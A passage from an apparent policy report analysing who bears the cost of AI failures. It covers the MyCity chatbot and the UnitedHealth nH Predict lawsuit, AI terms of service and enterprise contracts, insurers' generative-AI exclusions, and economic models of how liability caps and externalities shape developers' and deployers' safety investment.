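New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The following spring, reporters revealed that it was advising owners to break the law, but the city left it online until a new mayor shut it down. Mayor Adams had argued that the city had to try new technology in real conditions to fix its faults. The chatbot gave business owners quick answers at any hour, but those who followed bad advice risked penalties, and their workers could lose pay.

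The insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that the company knew the tool was usually wrong but still used it to end payment for care that doctors considered necessary. They allege that the insurer saved money while patients paid for care themselves or went without it.

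UnitedHealth denies the allegations. The company says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions and only helps caregivers plan what support a patient may need. It says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to pursue others, including breach of contract. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

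The families put the tool's error rate at 90%, the share of appealed denials that they say were overturned. This isn't a reliable error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which matters more for the insurer's incentives. If patients appeal two of every 1,000 denials, the insurer has to reverse at most two, however many of the other 998 were wrong.

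Ford says it misjudged the technology when it used AI in quality control. A company that overrates a system doesn't knowingly accept its defects, at least until it sees the results. A carmaker also has a reason to correct such a mistake, because it pays for many faults through warranty repairs and recalls. The police and, if the families are right, UnitedHealth bore less of the harm from their errors.

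### Why incident databases rarely show what deployers knew

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news about AI incidents. Both help researchers see which kinds of harm journalists are reporting.

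Both also depend on what journalists can find out. The AI Incident Database includes a press report on the police case that gives the laboratory's error rates, the Home Office's response and the commissioners' criticism. The reversal of the higher threshold became public separately, about a week after the Home Office published the test, because Wilding and Boffey obtained internal police documents. Without those documents, it would have looked as if officials had found a problem and bought a replacement.

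Journalists usually hear about an AI failure from someone it harmed, who can describe the harm but not what the deployer knew beforehand. Evidence of that knowledge is in test results, emails and meeting minutes, which may emerge years later or not at all. An incident record based on the first week of coverage therefore often does not establish whether the deployer had measured the defect, had chosen not to test for it or did not know it existed.

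Some known defects never appear in incident databases. A person whom police question after a false match may never learn that software suggested them, and if nobody logged the search, a journalist can't find it either. Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents, because the databases don't record how often organizations used AI without a reported problem. One entry may cover a single wrong answer or years of searches by every police force in the country.

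The known cases probably also overrepresent public bodies. British ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, and journalists can use freedom-of-information laws to request a city's or a police force's records. A private company can usually keep its test results to itself unless an employee leaks them or a court orders their release. The shortage of well-documented corporate cases is therefore weak evidence that companies accept known defects less often than governments do.

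## Who pays when the system fails: contracts and insurance

When an AI system makes a mistake, the person it harms bears the loss first. The deployer has to pay only if that person notices the mistake and has a legal claim. A deployer that has to pay may claim on its insurance or demand money from the developer under their contract. An insurer that pays usually takes over the deployer's right to sue the developer, but it can recover no more than the deployer could have.

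Much of the loss may never reach the deployer. If very few patients appeal, as the families suing UnitedHealth allege, patients bear nearly all the cost of any wrong denials. When losses do reach the deployer, four kinds of contract clause help determine who pays. A warranty is a promise that a product has a certain quality, and a disclaimer denies any such promise. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually when an outsider sues that party.

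### Terms of service for AI coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The tools were ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph's Cody, Google's Gemini, Amazon's CodeWhisperer and JetBrains' AI assistant. Providers generally give users any rights the providers hold in the generated code, and make users responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful.

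| Provider | What the user agrees to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Check whether output is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Use Claude at their own risk, and recover at most what they paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| GitHub | Take full responsibility for Copilot's suggestions, including whether they break the law |
| Replit | Accept that code may be wrong, and cover Replit's losses from their use of the platform |
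| Cursor | Cover claims over unauthorized use, legal violations or content they submit |
| JetBrains | Cover claims over their inputs and outputs |

Replit, Cursor and JetBrains disclaim liability for users' losses and also require users to indemnify them, so a user may have to pay for the provider's losses.

These terms suit a tool that suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. They are a poorer fit for an agent that changes many files with little supervision, because they treat whatever the agent does as the user's own act. Treude points out that programmers may see these duties only when they open an account, since the product itself rarely mentions them. A provider can therefore make programmers responsible for checking the tool's work without their knowing it.

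### Business contracts with the developers

Businesses get somewhat better terms than consumers. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's standard services agreement from May 2025 and a version of that agreement for federal agencies, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, federal |
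|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service will match its documentation | The service will match its documentation |
| Promise that answers are accurate | None | None | None |
| Who must check the answers | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Cap on most claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for injury or death caused by negligence |
| Copyright claims against the customer | Developer pays, without a cap | Developer pays, without a cap | Developer pays, without a cap |
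| Outsiders' claims against the developer | Customer pays if they concern its data or certain forbidden uses | Customer pays if they concern its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Customer makes no promise to pay |

OpenAI replaced its standard terms in January 2026, but *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, indicates that the 12-month cap remains.

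OpenAI doesn't promise to correct defects, and Anthropic's liability cap applies even if Anthropic knew in advance that the damage was possible. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, including lost data, so a customer whose agent deleted a database might recover nothing for the data itself. OpenAI's cap doesn't cover gross negligence or willful misconduct, so a customer could argue that selling a model with a serious known defect was one or the other. That argument would be difficult to make if OpenAI had published the failure rate and told customers to check the output.

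The standard OpenAI agreement can even shift a loss from OpenAI to its customer. Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the chatbot gives a shopper dangerous advice, and the shopper sues OpenAI. Under the agreement, the retailer must cover OpenAI's costs, without a cap, because the claim concerns the retailer's application.

Developers treat copyright differently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity has six exclusions, including cases where customers turn off OpenAI's filters or should have known that the output was infringing. Google Cloud covers claims over both its training data and its models' output, and customers don't have to amend their contracts to get this protection. The covered services include Gemini and Google's image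 and video models.

Developers have good reasons to cover copyright claims and leave customers responsible for wrong answers. They chose the training data, which customers can't inspect, so they are in the best position to prevent infringement. The damage from a wrong answer depends heavily on how the customer uses it. A false sentence that is harmless in a brainstorming session could be ruinous in a loan decision. But this reasoning doesn't fit defects such as prompt injection. Customers can do little about it beyond restricting what the model can access, while developers can train the model to resist it.

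Copyright indemnities also show that developers will accept open-ended losses if it helps them sell. Google said its indemnity would give customers the assurance they needed to use generative AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms contain no comparable promise for false statements, data leaks or unauthorized actions. OpenAI's newest terms make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising the agents appropriately for the task.

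### How a cap weakens the reason to fix a defect

The invented firm described earlier uses an AI that gets 5% of 1 million answers wrong each year, and each error costs the firm $40 and the customer $100. Cutting the error rate to 3% would cost the developer $1.5 million. Suppose the firm's whole AI bill of $0.5 million a year goes to the developer, and the developer has to compensate for errors.

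| What the developer must pay for | Cost at 5% errors | Cost at 3% errors | Saved by the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | $7.0 million | $4.2 million | $2.8 million |
| The firm's losses | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| The firm's losses, up to 12 months' fees | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Nothing |

With the cap, the developer pays $0.5 million whether or not it fixes the defect, because the losses exceed the cap either way. If ten identical firms used the model, a single $1.5 million fix would save $8 million for a developer that paid for all their losses, but would still save nothing for a developer under the cap. The developer has even less reason to act under the actual contracts, because they disclaim accuracy, so a wrong answer usually isn't a breach and the developer owes nothing.

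Even with liability capped, the developer could profit from fixing a defect by charging more for the better version. Each of the ten firms should be willing to pay up to $0.8 million extra, so the developer could sell them the improvement for far more than it cost. The cap does much more harm when buyers can't see the difference in error rates before they buy, because the developer then can't charge for the fix and doesn't lose money by leaving it out.

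There is also a good case for capping developers' liability. A developer that charges 50 cents per query can't see what each answer is for, and if it had to insure every customer's worst outcome, it would have to charge careful customers for the losses of reckless ones. Deployers also control much of the risk, since they choose the task, the permissions and the amount of human review. If the developer covered all losses, deployers would have little reason to review answers. A cap of several years' fees, or a separate higher cap for defects that only the developer can fix, would give both some reason to prevent losses. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms include such a cap for wrong answers.

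### What large buyers can negotiate

A small business generally has to accept the posted terms, but a very large buyer can get better ones, as the federal version of OpenAI's agreement shows. That version drops the customer's promise to cover OpenAI's losses and replaces private arbitration with the federal process for contract disputes. OpenAI must also refund unused fees if it discontinues a service the agency has bought. The standard agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer for breaking its policies, but the federal version allows suspension only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency.

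Not all of this comes from bargaining power. Federal agencies generally can't promise to cover another party's unlimited future losses, because that would commit money Congress hasn't approved, and federal law already prescribes how to resolve contract disputes. Other clauses stayed the same even for the US government, which accepts the service without a promise of accuracy, checks the output itself, and can recover no more than a year's fees for most losses. If an agency used the model to help decide benefit claims and had to redo thousands of them, the cap would apply.

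Large private buyers negotiate too, but they seldom publish the terms they agree. Some of their demands can be seen in the contract terms they seek from smaller suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), which examines how the European Union's AI law affects companies in four African countries, lists warranties, audit rights, notice of incidents and indemnities among buyers' demands. A supplier may have to provide evidence about testing and performance to keep European customers, even where the law doesn't apply to it. The study is based on legal texts and business scenarios, so it doesn't show how often buyers insist on these terms.

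Vendors that build products on someone else's model may owe their customers far more for a failure than they can recover from the model's developer. Suppose a vendor pays a developer $100,000 a year, can recover no more than that if the model fails, and sells a hiring tool to a bank that insists on a $5 million indemnity. If the model causes the tool to fail, the vendor could owe the bank $5 million and recover at most $100,000. The vendor may also be unable to find out how likely such a failure is. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on what a company must document when it puts another company's model into a hiring system. They found that the company building the system is responsible for its legal compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs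 from the model's developer.

### Public buyers in Europe and the United States

Public bodies can share the work of negotiating by using standard clauses. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model clauses for AI in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The supplier promises to manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach agreed levels of accuracy and security, and the buyer gets a right to audit. Using the clauses is voluntary. They leave liability to the rest of the contract, so a city could adopt all of them and still accept a 12-month liability cap.

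American federal rules bind agencies instead of offering them a template. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires contracts to, among other things, bar vendors from training on nonpublic government data without consent and guard against dependence on one vendor. Agencies must also be able to monitor the performance of systems whose use has a high impact on people's rights or safety. A July 2025 executive order requires language models sold to the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Contracts should charge the cost of shutting a system down to any vendor that fails to comply and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time.

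The European clauses cover more properties and give the buyer more evidence about each, but only the American order attaches a specific cost to a failure of truthfulness. How much pressure this puts on developers depends on whether agencies can measure truthfulness well enough to prove a breach. Neither approach compensates a benefit claimant or a suspect when the system is wrong.

### Paying for observed performance

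A buyer could also pay less for poor work. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies how to do this when a provider can secretly send requests to a cheaper, worse model. A buyer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether it came from the worse model or the better one failed by chance. Most AI customers can also leave whenever they like, which makes simple payment rules fail.

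Paying a provider for each success can encourage it to use a worse model. Suppose a buyer wants one task done and leaves as soon as it succeeds. The provider then earns one payment whichever model it uses. In the data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. If an attempt with Sonnet costs $1, a success costs $2 on average with Sonnet and about $5.50 with Opus, so the provider earns more by using Sonnet and letting the buyer try again.

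The opposite rule is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. For a contract of fixed length, this is the cheapest way to make the provider use the good model. It stops working if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and has no reason to spend money on quality.

Velasevic and colleagues propose basing payment on a running statistical test. After each task, the buyer compares how likely the results so far would be with the good model and with the cheap one. With the success rates above, a success is 1.22 times as likely with Opus as with the cheap model, and a failure is 0.78 times as likely. The payment depends on the combined evidence when the buyer leaves. They prove that a contract of this form makes the good model the provider's better choice whatever rule the buyer uses for leaving, and does so with the smallest possible maximum payment.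 They also give an approximate version for buyers who don't know the models' success rates.

If the models perform similarly, the buyer needs many results to tell them apart. Six successes in ten tasks would be only about 1.2 times as likely from Opus as from Sonnet, while 61 successes in 100 tasks would be about 11 times as likely. Large buyers collect this evidence faster, which gives them an advantage even before they negotiate. The maximum payment also has to rise when the good model costs more or is harder to distinguish from the cheap one.

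In principle, such a contract could reward an alignment property as easily as general ability. A hospital could count a summary as a success only if it contained no invented facts, and the developer would then lose money by supplying a less truthful model. But the hospital would have to check the summaries, which may take experts many hours. The method also works much better for frequent failures than for rare ones, and it leaves out harms the buyer doesn't measure. The analysis assumes that the buyer can propose its own payment rule, but few of the businesses on standard terms have the bargaining power to do so.

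### Insurers begin to exclude generative AI

For many years, ordinary business insurance neither mentioned nor excluded AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the main exclusion removes cover from commercial general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that this exclusion is optional for insurers, and that the insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion.

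Verisk's new general liability exclusions define generative AI broadly. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, the definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The phrase "arising out of" is also loose. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording as companies use AI for tasks from drafting marketing materials to screening job applicants. If an employee rewrites an AI-drafted advertisement and the result defames a competitor, the insurer could argue that the claim arose out of the AI's draft, while the company could argue that it arose out of the employee's changes.

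Insurers seem to have taken up the exclusions quickly. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that regulatory filings for them were rising, but that it was unclear how many policies would contain them. By September they were on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. Exclusions in those policies matter more when AI gives wrong answers, since bad advice usually costs people money without injuring anyone.

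According to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, so a company may learn whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. Policies didn't mention cyberattacks either, until insurers excluded them from general policies and sold separate ones. Cyber or property policies might also cover some AI failures. Jones Day gives the example of a failed logistics system that disrupts a supply chain.

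Gaps in cover existed before the exclusions had time to spread. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026) summarizes a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher of more than 1,200 businesses. One in five respondents from the insurance industry said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those said insurance fully covered it. Gallagher sells insurance, so it benefits if businesses worry about gaps, but these respondents were in a position to know.

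Exclusions could make deployers more careful. If the invented firm had a policy that covered all its losses from errors at a flat price, a better model would save it nothing, and it would have no reason to pay for one. Without cover, it bears its $2 million in losses itself and should again be willing to pay up to $0.8 million for the 3% version. But an exclusion has this effect only if the firm knows it has lost its cover. Many businesses have lost cover without realizing it, according to Erin Kenneally, the founder of a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, whose view *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports.

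### Insurers that sell cover for AI

A few insurers, however, have chosen to cover AI. Munich Re, a large German company, began insuring the performance of AI systems in 2018. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London started offering cover through Armilla, which assesses a model before insuring it and pays if the model later performs much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links its insurance to a standard for AI agents that includes tests for invented answers, data leaks and resistance to attack.

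Insurance that pays when performance drops doesn't cover a defect the buyer knows about. If a model tests at 95% accuracy and falls to 85%, the policy may cover losses from the additional errors, but the buyer pays for losses from the original 5%. Insurance generally protects against surprises, so a deployer that knowingly accepts a defect usually has to bear its expected cost.

These insurers could still give clients a reason to avoid the defects they test for. An insurer with hundreds of clients can afford tests that a small firm can't, and it loses money if it misjudges the results. If it charged the hypothetical firm $0.8 million less for using the 3% version, the firm would have the same reason to buy that version as it would without insurance. Customers would then tell the developer how much the defect costs them.

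It is unclear how far premiums already work this way. An insurer that covers a model's performance has to estimate how likely the model is to fail, so the premium presumably reflects test results, but insurers keep these prices private. There is less sign of such a link for ordinary liability cover. Kenneally told Hinton that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it, and her company aims to provide the evidence they need to set a price. She also said that standard cybersecurity controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents, though she has an interest in the figure because her company sells an alternative. If the figure is roughly right, an insurer that asks a client about passwords and firewalls learns little about whether the client's chatbot will mislead a customer.

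### Firms that can't pay

Liability and insurance both work poorly when a firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores any possible loss beyond the value of its assets. It therefore takes too few precautions and does too much of the risky activity.

If the hypothetical firm is worth only $50 million, it counts just $0.5 million of the $2 million expected yearly loss from a rare AI failure, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that eliminated the risk for $1 million a year would prevent more loss than it costs, but the firm would go without it because the price exceeds the firm's own share of the loss.

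The firm also has little reason to insure. Full cover would cost at least $2 million a year, most of which would protect the firm's victims. If the law required the firm to buy the cover anyway, an insurer that could verify the safeguard could cut the premium by up to $2 million, and the firm would spend $1 million on the safeguard to get the discount. If the insurer couldn't verify the safeguard, it would charge the same premium with or without it, so the firm still wouldn't buy it, though its victims would be compensated.

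Small vendors and startups are the most likely to be in this position. The largest developers could pay for all but the most extreme losses, but a liability cap leads them to behave toward their customers as if they couldn't. If a contract limits what a developer can owe a customer to $0.5 million, a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has no more financial reason to prevent that customer's losses above the limit than a startup with $0.5 million in the bank. But the cap binds only those who signed the contract, so it doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer directly.

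## Economic models of how buyers' losses reach the developer

When an AI error costs someone money, standard contracts leave most of the loss with the deployer or a third party. The loss therefore affects the developer mainly through its sales, because deployers that lose money from errors should pay more for a model that makes fewer. Two classic results in economics explain why a seller may still earn too little from better quality, and two recent models apply similar reasoning to AI. The models use simple assumptions instead of market data, so they are better at showing what affects a developer's investment than at predicting its size.

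### Quality that buyers can't see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so both have the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell.

The market can collapse even if every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth only about $560 on average to buyers. At any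 price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so nobody trades.

"The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof, 1970) describes markets in which buyers judge a product by the average quality on the market. Its main lesson for AI is that the reward for improving a product in such a market goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who improved it.

The invented firm from earlier sections answers 1 million queries a year, its AI gets 5% of them wrong, and each error costs the firm $40. Suppose ten developers each supply ten such firms, and buyers know only the average error rate. One developer spends $1.5 million to cut its own rate to 3%, which saves its ten customers $8 million. But the average rate falls only to 4.8%, so each buyer will pay just $80,000 more, whichever developer it uses. The developer that made the improvement earns an extra $0.8 million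 and so loses $0.7 million, while its nine rivals can earn an extra $7.2 million between them without improving their own AI.

Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licensing. Standard AI contracts do not guarantee accurate answers. Brand names should work better, because customers can punish a seller by buying less from it later, and AI customers usually pay by the month or by use, so they can leave once they notice too many mistakes. The problem is therefore less serious for defects that deployers notice in daily work, such as clumsy summaries. It remains serious for rare failures and for errors that only a third party would notice, since a deployer may use a model for years without learning about them.

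### A price that suits the least interested customer

In 1975, Spence identified a different problem that arises even when buyers can see quality perfectly. If a seller offers one product at one price, it can charge more for better quality only if the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly, will pay more for it. Other buyers may value the improvement far more, but the price doesn't reflect that.

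In a model from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, a seller that produces q units of a given quality earns a profit of q × (v − c), where v is what the marginal buyer will pay for that quality and c is the cost of a unit. The seller improves quality until a further improvement would add as much to c as to v. To serve its customers as a group, it should instead compare the extra cost with the value of the improvement to the average buyer.

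Suppose a developer has ten customers, each of which will pay up to $0.5 million a year for a model with a 5% error rate. Four lose $40 per error and would pay $0.8 million more for a 3% rate. The other six lose $5 per error and would pay $0.1 million more. The improvement is worth $3.8 million to the ten customers together and costs $1.5 million.

| Developer's choice | Revenue | Revenue minus cost of the improvement |
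|---|---|---|
| Leave the model at 5% and charge $0.5 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Improve it, charge $0.6 million and keep all ten customers | $6.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Improve it, charge $1.3 million and keep four customers | $5.2 million | $3.7 million |
| Sell both versions, at $1.3 million and $0.5 million | $8.2 million | $6.7 million |

A developer that sells only one version leaves the defect in place, although removing it would be worth more than twice what it costs. If the developer sells two versions, the four firms with high losses get the model without the defect. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) note that sellers routinely offer more than one version, such as technology companies that sell basic and premium versions of the same software. But the other six firms keep the 5% model, even though giving them the better one would cost the developer almost nothing extra.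 If errors cost those six firms little because their customers bear the damage, the people most exposed to the errors get the worse model.

Spence's effect can also lead to more quality than the average buyer wants if the marginal buyer is unusually demanding. Security may be an example, since it was the most common obstacle to scaling AI agents in McKinsey's trust survey. A developer that wants to sell to the organizations holding back has a reason to improve security beyond what its existing customers would pay for.

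To correct the problem, a regulator needs to know how much the average buyer values quality, and Spence points out that market prices don't provide this information. For AI, even a perfect estimate would understate the value of quality to society whenever errors also harm third parties.

### One developer and several competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single developer that supplies a language model to several competing deployers. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies pay for such accidents through fines or lost reputation, and the developer pays nothing directly. The parties act in this order:

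1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The deployers compete by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy solves the model by working backward from the deployers' response, which the developer anticipates when it decides what to spend.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

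cost = a + b / N^β

Here N is the amount of useful safety training the model has received from both parties. The constant a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the loss that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. This form follows research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows, with each additional batch of data helping less than the one before.

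The deployer adds training until the next unit of data would cost as much as it saves. If A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ is the price of a unit of data, it wants a total safety level of

N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the developer supplies less than N, the deployer pays for the whole difference. Otherwise, the deployer adds nothing.

### What happens when outsiders bear half the loss

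The formula can be used to estimate how external harm affects safety, although Tsoy doesn't do this. If β = 1, A = 100, λ = 1 and b = 0.04, with money in millions of dollars, the deployer wants a safety level of 2. A model without extra safety training starts at a level of 1, so the deployer spends $1 million to raise it to 2.

If half of each loss falls on outsiders, the accidents are just as harmful, but the deployer's b halves to 0.02. The safety level drops by 29%, to 1.41, and there are 41% more of the accidents that training could prevent.

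| Share of the loss that the deployer bears | Safety level | Deployer's own spending | Increase in preventable accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | $1.00 million | None |
| Half | 1.41 | $0.41 million | 41% |
| A quarter | 1.00 | Nothing | 100% |
| A tenth | 1.00 | Nothing | 100% |

Spending falls much faster than safety because the model's starting safety level of 1 costs the deployer nothing. Once outsiders bear three quarters of the loss, the deployer stops spending, and shifting more of the loss to them has no further effect.

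The effect also depends on β, which is higher when training removes the defect more quickly. Halving the deployer's share of the loss increases preventable accidents by 59% if β is 2, but by only 26% if β is 0.5. External harm therefore increases preventable accidents by the largest percentage when the defect is easy to fix.

In an extension of the model, Tsoy gives each safety property its own values of b and β and finds that the same formula applies to each separately. A deployer could therefore train its AI heavily against false statements that drive away customers, while doing nothing about unequal error rates that hurt only third parties. If a failure costs deployers nothing, its b is zero, and neither they nor the developer has a commercial reason to reduce it in the economic model.

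### Why deployers may invest more than suits their industry

A deployer that reduces its accident costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The deployer gains from the sales it takes, but its rivals' losses mostly offset that gain for the industry as a whole.

If four deployers sell similar but not identical products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1), each deployer's gain from cutting its costs is exactly twice the industry's gain. In the example above, the deployers choose a safety level of 2 when they bear all the losses, but a level of 1.41 would maximize the industry's total profit.

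This extra investment isn't necessarily wasteful, because lower costs also lead to lower prices. When consumers' gains from those prices are counted, the best level of investment in the example is about 2.12, slightly more than the deployers choose. Deployers would exceed that level only if competition were more intense. This benchmark, which Tsoy calls market welfare, still leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

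Counting that harm usually raises the best level of safety, but not always. Safer AI makes a product cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of it, and each sale carries some risk that training can't remove. If most accidents come from that remaining risk, extra training could increase the total harm.

Competition can thus offset some of the deployers' neglect of outsiders' losses. When the four deployers bear only half the losses, they choose the same 1.41 that would maximize industry profit if they bore all the losses. But competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, so each has less to gain from investing. Tsoy finds that when there are few competitors, adding more can lower the total level of safety.

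### Why the developer may invest too little

The developer in this model bears no accident costs, but it can charge more for safer AI. Each fee gives the developer a share of the deployer's gain from using the AI, and that share depends on the developer's bargaining power. If the share is half, the developer pays the whole cost of its safety training but receives half the benefit.

The four deployers in the earlier example each spend $1 million to reach a level of 2. Training the model to that level for all of them would cost the developer $3 million, because its general data is less useful for any one task and it would need more of it. That is less than the $4 million the deployers spend in total, but the developer would recover only $2 million through higher fees, so it leaves the work to them.

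All five companies could gain if each deployer paid the developer $0.8 million in advance. In Tsoy's model they can't arrange this, because each deployer negotiates its fee separately, after the developer has decided what to spend. Each deployer also has a reason to let the other three pay, since it will receive the same model anyway.

Larger losses don't necessarily change the developer's decision. If accidents became twice as expensive, the four deployers would raise their safety level to 2.83, but the developer would still add nothing. This is because, as long as deployers do some training themselves, the developer's work only saves them the price of their own data, which doesn't depend on how harmful accidents are.

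With more customers, the losses do reach the developer. Suppose it supplies 27 deployers of the same kind, in a market large enough to keep A at 100. It can spread the cost of training across enough customers to raise the safety level to 3 by itself, and the deployers add nothing. If half the loss shifted to outsiders, the developer would cut its investment, the level would drop to 2.38, and preventable accidents would rise by about 26%. General-purpose models have many more than 27 customers, which suggests that developers should do most of the work on defects that those customers share. Deployers are more likely to be left to deal with defects that matter in only one industry.

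Tsoy finds that developers invest more in safety when they charge a fixed subscription than when they charge for each token (a small piece of text the model reads or writes). A fee per token adds to the cost of everything the deployer sells, so the deployer sells less. With the four deployers above, a developer with half the bargaining power would receive 50% of the gain from safer AI under a subscription but about 44% under fees per token.

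### Liability, fines and safety floors in Tsoy's model

Tsoy finds that a law moving part of deployers' existing losses onto the developer would raise the developer's fee but change nothing else, including how carefully the developer trains its AI model. The developer would charge more to cover its new liability, and deployers would pay the higher fee because their own losses had fallen by the same amount. This result comes from a version of Tsoy's economic model in which the parties can negotiate the deployer's own training along with the fee.

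The result depends on everyone knowing how safe the model is. When buyers can't see the error rate, as in Akerlof's market, a developer can't charge more for a safer model, but liability would still give it a reason to make one. The case for developer liability is therefore strongest for defects that deployers can't measure.

Making someone pay for losses that previously fell on outsiders does raise b. In the example where outsiders bear half the loss, a fine equal to their share would raise the safety level from 1.41 back to 2. A subsidy that halved the price of safety data would have the same effect. The fine reduces profits and might discourage some firms from using AI, while the subsidy costs the government money. If training can't prevent most of the accidents a new liability covers, the liability can even reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

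A safety floor, or legal minimum level of safety, can apply to developers or deployers. In Tsoy's model, neither kind of floor lowers safety. A floor for deployers has no effect if they already exceed it, and otherwise they do more training to meet it. In the example where the deployer bears all losses, a floor of 3 would cut preventable accidents by a third. Each deployer would spend another $1 million on training and save about $0.67 million in accident costs, for a net cost of $0.33 million. A very high floor could cost so much that deployers would stop using the AI.

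A legal minimum for the developer's safety work may save money without preventing any accidents. If the law required the developer with four customers to do the $3 million of training, the deployers would stop doing their own, and the safety level would remain at 2. The industry would save $1 million, because the developer can do the work once for everyone. To reduce accidents, the law would have to require more safety than the deployers were already providing.

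### How a safety floor can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about minimum safety standards for deployers. In its simplest model, one developer and one deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the AI to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Safer AI earns more revenue, but each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost.

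Suppose the developer and the deployer each receive half the revenue, revenue is 4 times the final safety level, and both cost constants are 1. Without regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 1 and the deployer raises it from 1 to 2. Revenue is then 8, so each receives 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

Now the law requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the 2 reached without the law. The developer can now invest nothing and leave the deployer to raise safety all the way from 0 to 1.6. The developer then keeps half of 6.4, or 3.2, which is more than before. The deployer keeps only 0.64, but this is still better than leaving the market, so it stays and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

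The developer can gain this way only because the floor guarantees that the deployer will make up much of the shortfall in safety. Without the floor, the deployer would add 1 unit of safety whatever it received, so a developer that invested nothing would have a product at level 1 and revenue of only 4.

| Floors | Developer raises safety to | Final safety | Developer keeps | Deployer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
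| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
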